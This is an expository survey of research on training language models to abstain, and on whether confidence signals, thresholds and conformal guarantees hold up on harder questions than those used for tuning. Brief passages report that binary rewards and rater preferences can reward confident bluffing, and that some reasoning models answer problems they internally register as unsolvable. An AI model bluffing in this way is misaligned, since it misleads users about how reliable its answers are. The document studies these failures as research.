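# Do abstention habits learned on easy examples survive on harder problems?

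## What abstention is and what makes a problem harder

A language model abstains when it declines a question instead of guessing, and developers can train it to do this. Suppose a developer runs a small model on a few thousand school arithmetic problems and checks its answers against the answer key. The developer keeps the correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. The model now declines many of the arithmetic problems it used to get wrong. Then a user gives it mathematics olympiad problems, nearly all of them beyond its ability. The model might decline most of them, or it might write a page of algebra and reach a wrong answer every time.

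The developer chose arithmetic because it is easy to check. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* why such choices are common. Hard questions need experts, cost more to label, and end up with more labelling mistakes. The paper notes that PhD students and graduates can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Training data therefore lean towards easy problems, while abstention matters most on hard ones, where the model makes most of its errors.

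### Answering, abstaining and deferring

Some definitions of abstention are broader than others. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts any refusal to answer, including the refusal of a harmful request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around questions that lack a definite answer, excludes safety refusals but counts any other response that avoids answering directly, such as "I don't know" or a statement of what information is missing. The narrower definition is the useful one for questions about difficulty. Under it, a model abstains when it declines to answer because its answer would probably be wrong or because no right answer exists.

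A system that defers declines to answer and passes the question to a person, a stronger model or some other system, which then answers it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that a system can learn to reject questions without access to the expert who will answer them, whereas learning to defer brings that expert into the training. An abstaining system needs to estimate only its own chance of being right, but a deferring system must also estimate the expert's, since there is little point in handing over a question that the expert will also get wrong.

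Selective prediction is the study of systems that may answer or abstain on each input. In the standard set-up, from *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), the system produces an answer and a confidence score *c* for each question, and shows the answer only if *c* reaches a chosen threshold. Any quantity that should be higher when the model is right can serve as the confidence score. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares several: the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, the stability of the answer when the question is reworded, and the model's own statement of how sure it is. Other researchers, including Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), train a probe, a small classifier that predicts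 from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be right.

Once a threshold is in place, coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calls this yield. Selective accuracy is the share of those answered questions that the system gets right. The confident-error rate is the share of *all* questions, answered or not, that the system answers wrongly, so it equals coverage multiplied by one minus selective accuracy. Because selective accuracy and the confident-error rate have different denominators, a system that answers five questions in a hundred and gets four of them wrong has a confident-error rate of only 4% but a selective accuracy of 20%.

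### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. It is well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A signal ranks well when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the figures are. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

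Ten invented questions show how far apart these can be:

| Question | Confidence | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | right |
| B | 98% | right |
| C | 97% | right |
| D | 96% | wrong |
| E | 95% | right |
| F | 94% | wrong |
| G | 93% | wrong |
| H | 92% | wrong |
| I | 91% | wrong |
| J | 90% | wrong |

The model gets four out of ten right and reports an average confidence of 94.5%, so its calibration is very poor, but its ranking is nearly perfect. In 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence (the exception is D with E), so the AUROC is 0.96. If a developer trusted the confidence figures and set the threshold at 80%, hoping for 80% accuracy, the model would answer all ten questions and get six wrong. With the threshold at 95%, it answers five questions and gets four right, which gives a coverage of 50%, a selective accuracy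 of 80% and a confident-error rate of 10%.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes the opposite case, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. The model's calibration is excellent, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline because it is the same for all of them.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with some labelled examples can rescale the confidences, and any rescaling that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. This can correct the scale without harming the ranking, but it cannot fix a bad ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for a related reason. The confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale, and a calibration measure would penalise it even if it ranked answers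 well. However, correcting the scale requires labelled examples, which again tend to be easy ones.

### Two reasons to abstain

Kamath and colleagues distinguish between questions that no system or person could answer from the information given and questions that a particular model would get wrong. "Anna gives away five sweets. How many does she have left?" is the first kind, because the number she started with is missing. An olympiad problem that the small model cannot solve is the second kind. A model should answer "I don't know" to both. Kirichenko and colleagues further divide unanswerable questions into cases where nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the facts have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context leaves out a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear.

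Whether a question is answerable depends mostly on the question itself, so it is the same for every model, and the wording often contains clues. Questions about recent events are an exception, because they depend on when a model's training data end. A question can also be answerable but beyond a particular model's ability, which can change each time a developer retrains the model.

A model can therefore learn one kind of abstention without the other. Kirichenko and colleagues make some of their unanswerable mathematics questions by deleting all but the final question of an ordinary problem. A model trained on these could learn to check whether the necessary quantities are present. Every olympiad problem passes that check, so the model would answer it. Conversely, a model that has learned to abstain when its confidence is low will still answer a question with a false premise if a fluent, probable-sounding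 answer is available. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that models' confidence was nearly the same whether a user's question had a false premise or a sound one. Better abstention on unanswerable questions is thus weak evidence of better abstention on hard ones.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Test designers measure how hard a question is for people by school grade, expert rating, or the share of students who get it wrong. A more refined method, item response theory, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and sets the chance of a right answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−*b*)). Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

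A question can also be hard for a particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues define a model's success rate on a question as the probability that it gives the right answer, and estimate it by running the model repeatedly, 50 times per question for their smaller models. The rate depends on what counts as success, since a model that fails a problem on a single attempt may get it right by majority vote over several. Difficulty can also be measured across a population of models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applies item response theory to the answers of several thousand language models, treating the models as the students.

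A question's structure can also make it hard. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, had a language model compare easy and hard questions and propose what separated them. For school word problems, one proposed feature was multistep bookkeeping, where each intermediate result feeds the next calculation. For logic puzzles, one was having to put five or more items in order. For sentences with an ambiguous reference, one was an intermediate event that the reader must supply to work out who or what is meant. Experimenters can vary difficulty by changing the structure. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes the typical design, in which a model is trained on plans with three steps and tested on plans with five.

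Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with what models get wrong. Counting, for example, is easy for people, but a language model can get it wrong. For abstention, the relevant measure is the model's own success rate, so a difficulty shift is a move to questions that the model gets wrong more often than those used to train or tune it. If a model solves college questions as often as high-school ones, moving it from one to the other is a poor test of whether its abstention habits survive on harder problems. Difficulty also differs from low confidence. Bao and colleagues point out that confidence concerns one model and one answer, while difficulty in the population sense concerns a question and everyone who attempts it. A model may therefore be confident, and right, on a question that most others get wrong.

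### Why harder questions are usually different questions

Olympiad problems differ from school arithmetic in subject and style as well as difficulty. School arithmetic consists of short word problems about things like sweets and bus fares, with numerical answers. Olympiad problems cover number theory, geometry and combinatorics, and some require a proof. If the model abstains badly on them, the cause could be the difficulty or the unfamiliar subject. If it abstains well, the cause is also unclear, because the model may have learned to say "I don't know" to anything that doesn't look like school arithmetic, in which case it would decline an easy geometry question too.

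*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports the same problem in pretraining text. Computer code scored as easy and, on one measure, biomedical abstracts scored as hard, so sorting the text by difficulty also sorted it by source. Grimbly encounters the problem with translation. If a model does worse on a question in an African language than on the same question in English, its confidence signals may be weaker in that language, or the translated question may be harder for it.

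One partial remedy is to stay with one type of problem and vary the number of steps, as Hase and colleagues do with school word problems, where two or three steps count as easy and six to eleven as hard. Another is to match questions on a difficulty score before comparing anything else, which is one of Grimbly's methods. Neither holds everything fixed. For example, an eight-step problem is usually longer than a two-step one.

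### Signal, threshold and willingness

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) treats abstention as two stages, an idea from research on human and animal decisions. First a confidence signal forms, then a policy compares it with a threshold to determine whether the model answers. The threshold can be implicit, and Kumaran and colleagues infer it from behaviour as the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. In other systems a developer sets the threshold by hand, and Chow's rule gives the best setting based on the penalty for a wrong answer.

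A third component is whether the output follows from that comparison. This can be called "willingness", meaning only how reliably a model abstains when its confidence is below the threshold. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that have internal signals of uncertainty but often fail to put them into words. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports reasoning models that register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway.

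Threshold and willingness are hard to separate, since a model that never abstains could also be described as having a threshold of zero. Varying the stakes helps to distinguish them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and then raise it. If a model abstains more as the penalty grows, it has a working threshold, though perhaps in the wrong place. If its behaviour does not change, its confidence is not governing its decisions.

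On the olympiad problems each component would fail in its own way:

- If the signal fails, right and wrong answers come with the same confidence, and no threshold can pick out the ones to decline. The model may still abstain often, which can pass for success, but it declines the few problems it could have solved as readily as the rest.
- If the threshold fails, the ranking survives and the cut-off is in the wrong place. Suppose that on ten olympiad problems the model reports the same ten confidences as in the table, and only the 99% answer is right. The ranking is now perfect, yet the 95% threshold that gave a selective accuracy of 80% gives 20%. A cut-off can also be too strict, and the model then declines problems it would have solved, which is over-abstention.
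- If willingness fails, confidence is low and an answer appears regardless. Kirichenko and colleagues describe reasoning models whose working expresses doubt and whose final answer expresses none.

These problems need different fixes. Resetting a misplaced threshold may take only some labelled hard questions, but a signal that no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones needs to be replaced. If the problem is the model's willingness to abstain, a developer can retrain the model or apply an external threshold to its reported confidence.

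### How developers train the habit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on examples. The model has already learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces text one token at a time. The developer supplies questions paired with the desired responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make those responses more probable. The "I don't know" examples in the arithmetic case work this way, and Wen and colleagues survey several similar datasets. Making such examples requires an answer key. The examples reflect what the model could do when the developer collected them, so they go out of date as the model improves. They also show only the desired output, so they don't indicate why "I don't know" was the right response to a question, for example whether the reason was low confidence, large numbers or the question's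 length.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies scores instead of finished responses. The model attempts each problem, often many times, and a program rewards each attempt by comparing its final answer with the key. The algorithm then makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring, in both tests and training, rewards models for guessing, as exams reward students. A ternary reward scores abstentions differently from wrong answers, for instance by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The reward can strengthen abstention only if the model already abstains sometimes, which is one reason to fine-tune it on some examples of abstention first.

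For many questions, no program can check the answer, so developers use a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a response and returns a score. They commonly train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning or are used to choose the best of several candidate answers. Gu and colleagues also list reward models among the possible sources of a confidence signal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a reward model trained on their choices can reward bluffs. Raters' judgements are also likely to be least reliable on hard questions, where bluffs are hardest to spot.

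## What theory predicts when the questions get harder

### Chow's rule

A model should be more confident before it answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −*L* and an abstention 0, and the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right. Answering then scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which equals (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*. Since abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

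With *L* = 1 the threshold is 50%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. With *L* = 4 the threshold is 80%, and the same answer scores −1 on average, so the model should abstain.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the rule for pattern-recognition systems. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives it for language models in the form above, but also proves that training a model on these scores can push it towards abstaining on everything. Chow's rule is optimal for a system that knows the true probabilities, but developers usually estimate the probabilities and plug the estimates into the rule, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes.

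The formula does not include difficulty. If a model's confidence always equalled its real chance of being right, an 80% threshold would work as well for olympiad problems as for school arithmetic. The model would abstain more often on the olympiad problems, because fewer of its answers would reach 80%, but at least 80% of the answers it gave would still be right. The rule also tolerates some miscalibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the confidence falls. A model that reports 96% confidence therefore still makes the right decision if its real chance of being right is 88%, but not if it is 60%.

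The rule's success therefore depends on whether calibration holds on the harder questions, at least near the threshold. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define calibration relative to a particular distribution of inputs, and note that a model can be well calibrated on familiar data and badly calibrated elsewhere. In an invented example, a model reports 90% confidence on every school problem, short or long. It gets 98% of the short problems and 50% of the long ones right, and five in six of the developer's problems are short. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated on those problems. If a user sends only long problems, the model still reports 90% confidence but gets half of them wrong. With *L* = 4, it loses 1.5 points per question on average, when it could have abstained and lost nothing. For the rule to work on any selection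 of questions, confidence has to match accuracy on each kind of question separately, which is a much stronger condition than matching it on average.

Once the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold may no longer be best. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, got a better trade-off between errors and abstentions on remote-sensing images by using a different threshold for each class. A developer could likewise set a higher threshold for long problems than for short ones, but would need labelled long problems to do so.

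### The same signal, more errors

A user sees a wrong answer only if the model gets the question wrong *and* its confidence passes the threshold. This gives an identity that Gu and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

confident-error rate = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers that pass the threshold)

Suppose 40% of wrong answers pass the confidence filter. On questions where the model is 90% accurate, the confident-error rate is 10% × 40% = 4%. On questions where it is 50% accurate, the rate is 50% × 40% = 20%. The rate is five times higher because there are five times as many wrong answers, even though the confidence signal filters out the same share of them.

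If we also suppose that 95% of right answers pass, the other measures follow:

| Accuracy before abstaining | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Confident-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 89.5% | 95.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 20.9% | 36% |

AUROC can be the same in all three rows because it depends only on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. A researcher who reported only AUROC could therefore miss the deterioration between the first row and the last.

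The model cannot stay calibrated after this change, however. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right equal the model's overall odds of being right, multiplied by a factor that depends on the confidence. When accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the overall odds fall from 9 to 1 to even, so the odds at every level of confidence shrink by a factor of nine. If the model was calibrated before, an answer with 80% confidence had odds of 4 to 1 and now has odds of 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance of being right. To restore the 80% chance that *L* = 4 requires, the developer would have to raise the confidence threshold to 97.3%, where the odds used to be 36 to 1.

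Conversely, a model that stays calibrated must let through a smaller share of its wrong answers as its accuracy drops. If a calibrated model answers only when it is at least 80% confident, it gives at least four right answers for each wrong one. If it can solve only 10 problems in 100, at most 10 right answers can pass, and therefore at most 2.5 of the 90 wrong ones, which is under 3%. A signal that still passes 40% of wrong answers is far above that limit, however well it ranks answers.

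### What abstaining adds to accuracy

Gu and colleagues also derive how much accuracy a system gains by abstaining. Write *p* for the accuracy before abstaining, *r* for the share of right answers that pass the threshold and *w* for the share of wrong answers that pass. Coverage is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and selective accuracy is *pr* divided by coverage. Subtracting *p* from selective accuracy and simplifying gives

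gain in accuracy = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*) / coverage

The difference *r* − *w* measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones at that threshold. If it is zero, abstaining removes the same proportion of each, and the remaining answers are exactly as accurate as the original set. A stricter threshold at which *r* and *w* were still equal would only reduce the number of answers. If *w* exceeds *r*, abstaining lowers selective accuracy.

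The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes the gain small when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. With the pass rates in the table (*r* = 95%, *w* = 40%), abstaining adds about 6 percentage points at 90% accuracy, 20 at 50% and 11 at 10%, with a peak of 21 points at about 39%. By this measure, abstention can therefore look more useful on harder questions even though the user receives several times as many wrong answers.

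Experiments by Gu and colleagues fit this pattern. They had each model write 16 solutions to a problem, took a weighted vote among the final answers, and used the winning answer's share of the vote as the confidence. They set the threshold with 200 labelled questions from the same benchmark as the test. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-8B went from 53% accuracy to 83% while answering 55% of the problems. On school mathematics, the larger Qwen3-14B went from 88% to 91% while answering 96%, because it had less room to improve. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, *r* − *w* was small and abstaining helped little.

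A developer can estimate *p*, *r* and *w* from labelled questions and use them to predict selective accuracy at any threshold before deployment. The predictions were close in these experiments, but the tuning and test questions came from the same source. All three can change on harder questions, and a higher threshold may not make up for the change. Gu and colleagues prove that selective accuracy keeps rising with the threshold if wrong answers drop out faster than right ones at every step. But if a model's worst mistakes are also its most confident, raising the threshold may discard mostly right answers.

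### Conformal risk control

Gu and colleagues chose their thresholds by conformal risk control, a general method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. A developer first decides on a tolerable confident-error rate, say 10%, and then takes these steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled tuning questions, run the model on them, and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
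2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that pass.
3. Add one to the count, as though the next question were certain to produce a confident error, and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 10%.

With 200 tuning questions, 19 wrong answers may pass, because 20/201 is just under 10% and 21/201 is over it.

The proof starts by pooling the 200 tuning questions with the next user's question and supposing that all 201 right answers are known. The ideal threshold is the lowest one at which at most 10% of the 201 answers are confident errors. It depends on which questions are in the pool but not on their order. If the user's question is equally likely to be any of the 201, its chance of being a confident error at the ideal threshold is therefore at most 10%. The threshold from step 4 is never lower than the ideal one, because step 3 counts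 the user's question as a confident error. Raising a threshold turns some answers into abstentions and never creates a confident error, so the 10% limit also holds at the threshold from step 4.

The method needs no assumptions about the model or the quality of its confidence signal. If the signal is useless, the threshold rises until the system hardly answers, and the limit still holds. But the proof requires a loss that cannot increase as the threshold rises. Selective accuracy can move in either direction, so the guarantee does not cover it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the method can miss its target by almost the whole range of the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares several fixes. One replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one.

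The limit is also an average over the draw of the tuning questions and the next question, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. A system can therefore meet the limit and still perform very poorly on hard questions, even when the mix of questions is the same as in tuning. If 90% of questions are easy, and the system makes confident errors on 2% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, its overall rate of confident errors is 9.8%, which would meet a 10% limit.

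The bag argument assumes that the 201 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from a single pool satisfy this assumption, but two hundred arithmetic problems followed by an olympiad problem do not, because anyone could pick out the olympiad problem, and its chance of being a confident error may be far above the average for the bag. In the earlier example, a threshold that exactly met a 4% target at 90% accuracy gave 20% at 50% accuracy. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend directly to such shifts, and they measure how much worse the results get when a threshold set on one benchmark is applied to another.

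### When the shift is limited

Part of the guarantee still holds if the test set contains the same kinds of question in different proportions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the developer can restore the guarantee by weighting each kind of tuning question by its share of the test set divided by its share of the tuning set. Suppose the tuning set has 180 short problems and 20 long ones, while half of the test problems are long. Each long problem then counts five times and each short one five-ninths of a time, so the two groups have equal influence.

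This requires the developer to know the proportions or estimate them from unlabelled test questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to later work. The link between a question and its right answer must also stay the same. Above all, the tuning set must include the hard questions. The rarer a kind of question is in the tuning set, the more weight it gets, and beyond a certain weight the procedure always abstains on that kind.

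Without reweighting, the confident-error rate can grow by at most the largest factor by which any kind of question becomes more common from the tuning set to the test set. For example, if the test set is the harder half of the tuning questions, no kind of question is more than twice as common as before, so the rate can at most double.

Another bound uses the statistical distance between the two sources, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the tuning questions all come independently from one source and the test question from another, the confident-error rate is at most the target plus this distance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that adds up the distances for all the tuning questions, so with 200 of them, an average distance of 0.005 makes the bound useless. School arithmetic and olympiad problems hardly overlap, so their distance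 is close to 1 and neither bound rules out any error rate.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test questions

If the test questions can be anything, nobody can guarantee accurate answers to all of them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. A test question may be so different from the training questions that the training labels provide no information about it. And even a classifier that is rarely wrong on familiar questions gets some of them wrong, so a test set could consist entirely of copies of one such question.

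Goldwasser and colleagues recover a guarantee by letting the system abstain and by giving it the test questions, without their answers, before it selects which to answer. Both conditions are necessary. A system that cannot see the test questions in advance cannot detect when many of them resemble each other and have answers that the training data don't determine.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works on yes-or-no questions and a fixed family of classifiers. It first fits a classifier to the labelled training questions. It then searches the family for a rival that agrees with this classifier on the training questions but disagrees on many test questions, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share ε of the remaining test questions. The classifier's remaining answers can then be wrong on at most ε of the test set. This is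 because the true rule belongs to the family and agrees with the classifier on all the training questions, so if the classifier were wrong more often, the true rule would be another rival and the search would have continued.

The guarantee limits errors on the *test* questions and abstentions on questions like the *training* ones. No guarantee can usefully limit abstentions on test questions in general, because the system may need to abstain on all of them. The guarantee implies only that the abstention rate on test questions is at most the rate on training questions plus the statistical distance between the two sets of questions. When a system trains on school arithmetic and is tested on olympiad problems, that distance is so large that the system could abstain on every problem and still satisfy the bound.

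The amount of data needed depends on the family's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With *n* training and *n* test questions, the limits shrink roughly with the square root of *d*/*n*. For a very simple family with *d* = 10, the theorem limits test errors to about 20% at 95% certainty with 100,000 training and 100,000 test questions, and to about 7% with a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general.

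Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, do better by returning to Chow's fixed costs. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount *a*. (Scoring with *L* = 4 corresponds to *a* = 0.2.) Their algorithm considers every classifier in the family that fits the training data, and chooses its abstentions to minimise the cost in the worst case among them. The expected cost per question is then at most

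*a* × (statistical distance) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

The second term is the usual loss from learning with limited data, and it is under 0.004 for *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000. If 10% of the test questions lie in a region the training data never covered, the first term is 0.02, the same as if the system had known exactly where that region was and abstained only there. If the training and test sets do not overlap, the first term is 0.2, the same as the loss from abstaining on every question. The guarantee limits the system's loss on olympiad problems, but it doesn't ensure that the system solves any.

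Both algorithms also repeatedly need the best-fitting classifier in the family, which can be very hard to compute. Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives an algorithm that reduces this computation. It splits the questions by predicted label, trains further classifiers within each group to tell test questions from training questions, and abstains on those that are clearly test questions. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a related method on handwriting. They trained a system on lower-case letters, then tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It mostly abstained on the capitals and remained accurate on the rest.

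### Whether the guarantees reach language models

These theorems are mainly about yes-or-no labels, whereas language models write free text. A developer could still apply the theorems by using a classifier to predict whether the model's answer is right, such as the probes described earlier, which read a model's internal activations. A linear probe on 4,000 activations has a VC dimension of 4,001. For such a probe, the theorem for Rejectron would require roughly 260 million labelled answers to limit test errors to 10%, plus as many unlabelled ones from the hard test set.

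The assumptions are a more serious problem than the numbers. The theorems assume that a single rule in the family of classifiers labels both the training and test questions correctly. For a probe, this means that the same pattern of activations must indicate a right answer in school arithmetic and in olympiad geometry, which is exactly what the developer is trying to find out. Goldwasser and colleagues also allow for a rule that is slightly wrong on both sets, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If the best rule has an error rate η, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below the square root of η. If the best probe were wrong 4% of the time, that floor would be around 20%, up to a constant factor. Theorists are still extending this work to imperfect rules and to questions that arrive one at a time, as in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*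 (2026).

Conformal risk control applies to language models as they are, provided the developer can label some questions from the hard set and tune the threshold on them. A 5% target requires at least 19 labelled questions, and with only 19 the threshold has to be high enough to block every wrong answer. With 200, nine wrong answers may pass. If the model gets half of the 200 wrong, the threshold has to block at least 91 of its 100 wrong answers. How many right answers it also blocks depends on how well the confidence signal still separates right answers from wrong ones.

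## Tests on unchanged models: does the confidence signal carry over, and does the threshold?

A developer with no labelled hard questions has to set the threshold on easy ones and hope that it still works on hard ones. Several research groups have tried this without changing the answering model. They fit only the part that decides when to abstain, either a threshold on an existing confidence score or a small predictor of whether the answer will be right. They fit it on one set of questions and test it on another. Since the model stays the same, a failure on the new questions must come from the signal, the threshold or the marking of the answers.

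### Early tests on reading comprehension

Kamath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2020 with BERT, a language model far smaller than today's. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to answer each question by picking out a stretch of text from a passage. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other sets, which included news questions, trivia questions and HotpotQA. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 40% to 48% on four of the other sets, and 18% on the fifth.

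The first confidence score was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. When that probability was 60%, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% on the other datasets. A threshold that suited SQuAD would therefore be too lenient on the others.

They then trained a calibrator, a second and much smaller model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it used seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities among the candidate answers. Its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one of the other sets. The test mix contained a different set, which the calibrator had never seen. These are the averages over all 20 pairings:

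| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| A perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The best of these calibrators closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth at 90%. The coverage figures assume a threshold chosen using the test answers, so they measure only the ranking.

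The ranking suffered mainly because the test mixed two kinds of question. When all the test questions came from one set, the model's own probability did about as well as the calibrator. In the mixture, a trivia answer and a SQuAD answer with the same 60% probability ranked equally, although the trivia answer was much more likely to be wrong. A developer whose users send both easy and hard questions can thus get a poor overall ranking even if the ranking within each group is good.

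The calibrator helped most when its extra training set resembled the new set it was tested on. Training on trivia questions paired with web pages helped with other questions of that kind, but no training set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The calibrator also relied partly on passage length, which differs a lot between the sets. Without passage length as an input, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. All the new sets differed from SQuAD in subject, style and type of passage as well as in error rate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the problem was due to difficulty.

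Kamath and colleagues also retrained the answering model on a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions added, but this barely changed how well the system chose which answers to withhold. The result supports the view that abstaining on unanswerable questions and abstaining on hard ones are separate skills.

### A threshold tuned on school problems

Gu and colleagues tested the threshold itself, again with the winning answer's share of the vote among 16 solutions as the confidence. They set the threshold by conformal risk control on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and applied it unchanged to MATH, a set of competition problems. They repeated this with 20 random choices of the tuning problems. With a target of 5% confident errors, three small open models gave these average results on MATH:

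| Model | Accuracy before abstaining, GSM8K | Accuracy before abstaining, MATH | Confident-error rate on MATH | Coverage on MATH | Selective accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.6% | 58.7% | 34.1% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 86.8% | 62.3% | 15.0% | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 61.2% | 93.1% |

Gemma made nearly seven times as many confident errors as the target allowed. It also abstained less on the harder problems. With the same tuning, its coverage rose from about 86% on GSM8K to 90% on MATH. R1-Qwen made three times as many confident errors as allowed, but its coverage fell from 80% to 66%, and abstaining raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

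Gemma gets fewer than 10% of GSM8K problems wrong even without abstaining, so tuning it to a looser target of 10% produced a threshold that blocked almost no answers. With that threshold, Gemma answered 99.4% of MATH problems and had a confident-error rate of 40.9%, compared with 41.3% if it had never abstained. Models may make too few mistakes on easy problems for tuning to find a useful threshold.

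The confident-error rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold, so Gu and colleagues could split its growth into two factors. The difficulty factor is the ratio of the model's error rate on MATH to its error rate on GSM8K. The score factor is the same ratio for the share of wrong answers that pass. At the 5% target, the difficulty factor was 4.6 for Gemma and 2.9 for R1-Qwen, and the score factor was 1.7 for Gemma and 1.1 for R1-Qwen.

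For R1-Qwen, nearly all the growth in the confident-error rate came from the larger number of mistakes, and the signal filtered out almost as large a share of them as before. Gemma also made more mistakes, but its signal got worse at filtering them, with about 48% of wrong answers passing the threshold on GSM8K and about 83% on MATH. Even if the share had stayed at 48%, Gemma's confident-error rate on MATH would have been about 20%, four times the target.

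Another measure of the signal is the gap between the share of right answers that pass the threshold and the share of wrong answers that do. The published figures imply that, at these thresholds, the gap shrank from about 52 to 42 percentage points for R1-Qwen and from about 39 to 12 for Gemma. R1-Qwen mostly needed a new threshold, but Gemma also needed a better signal.

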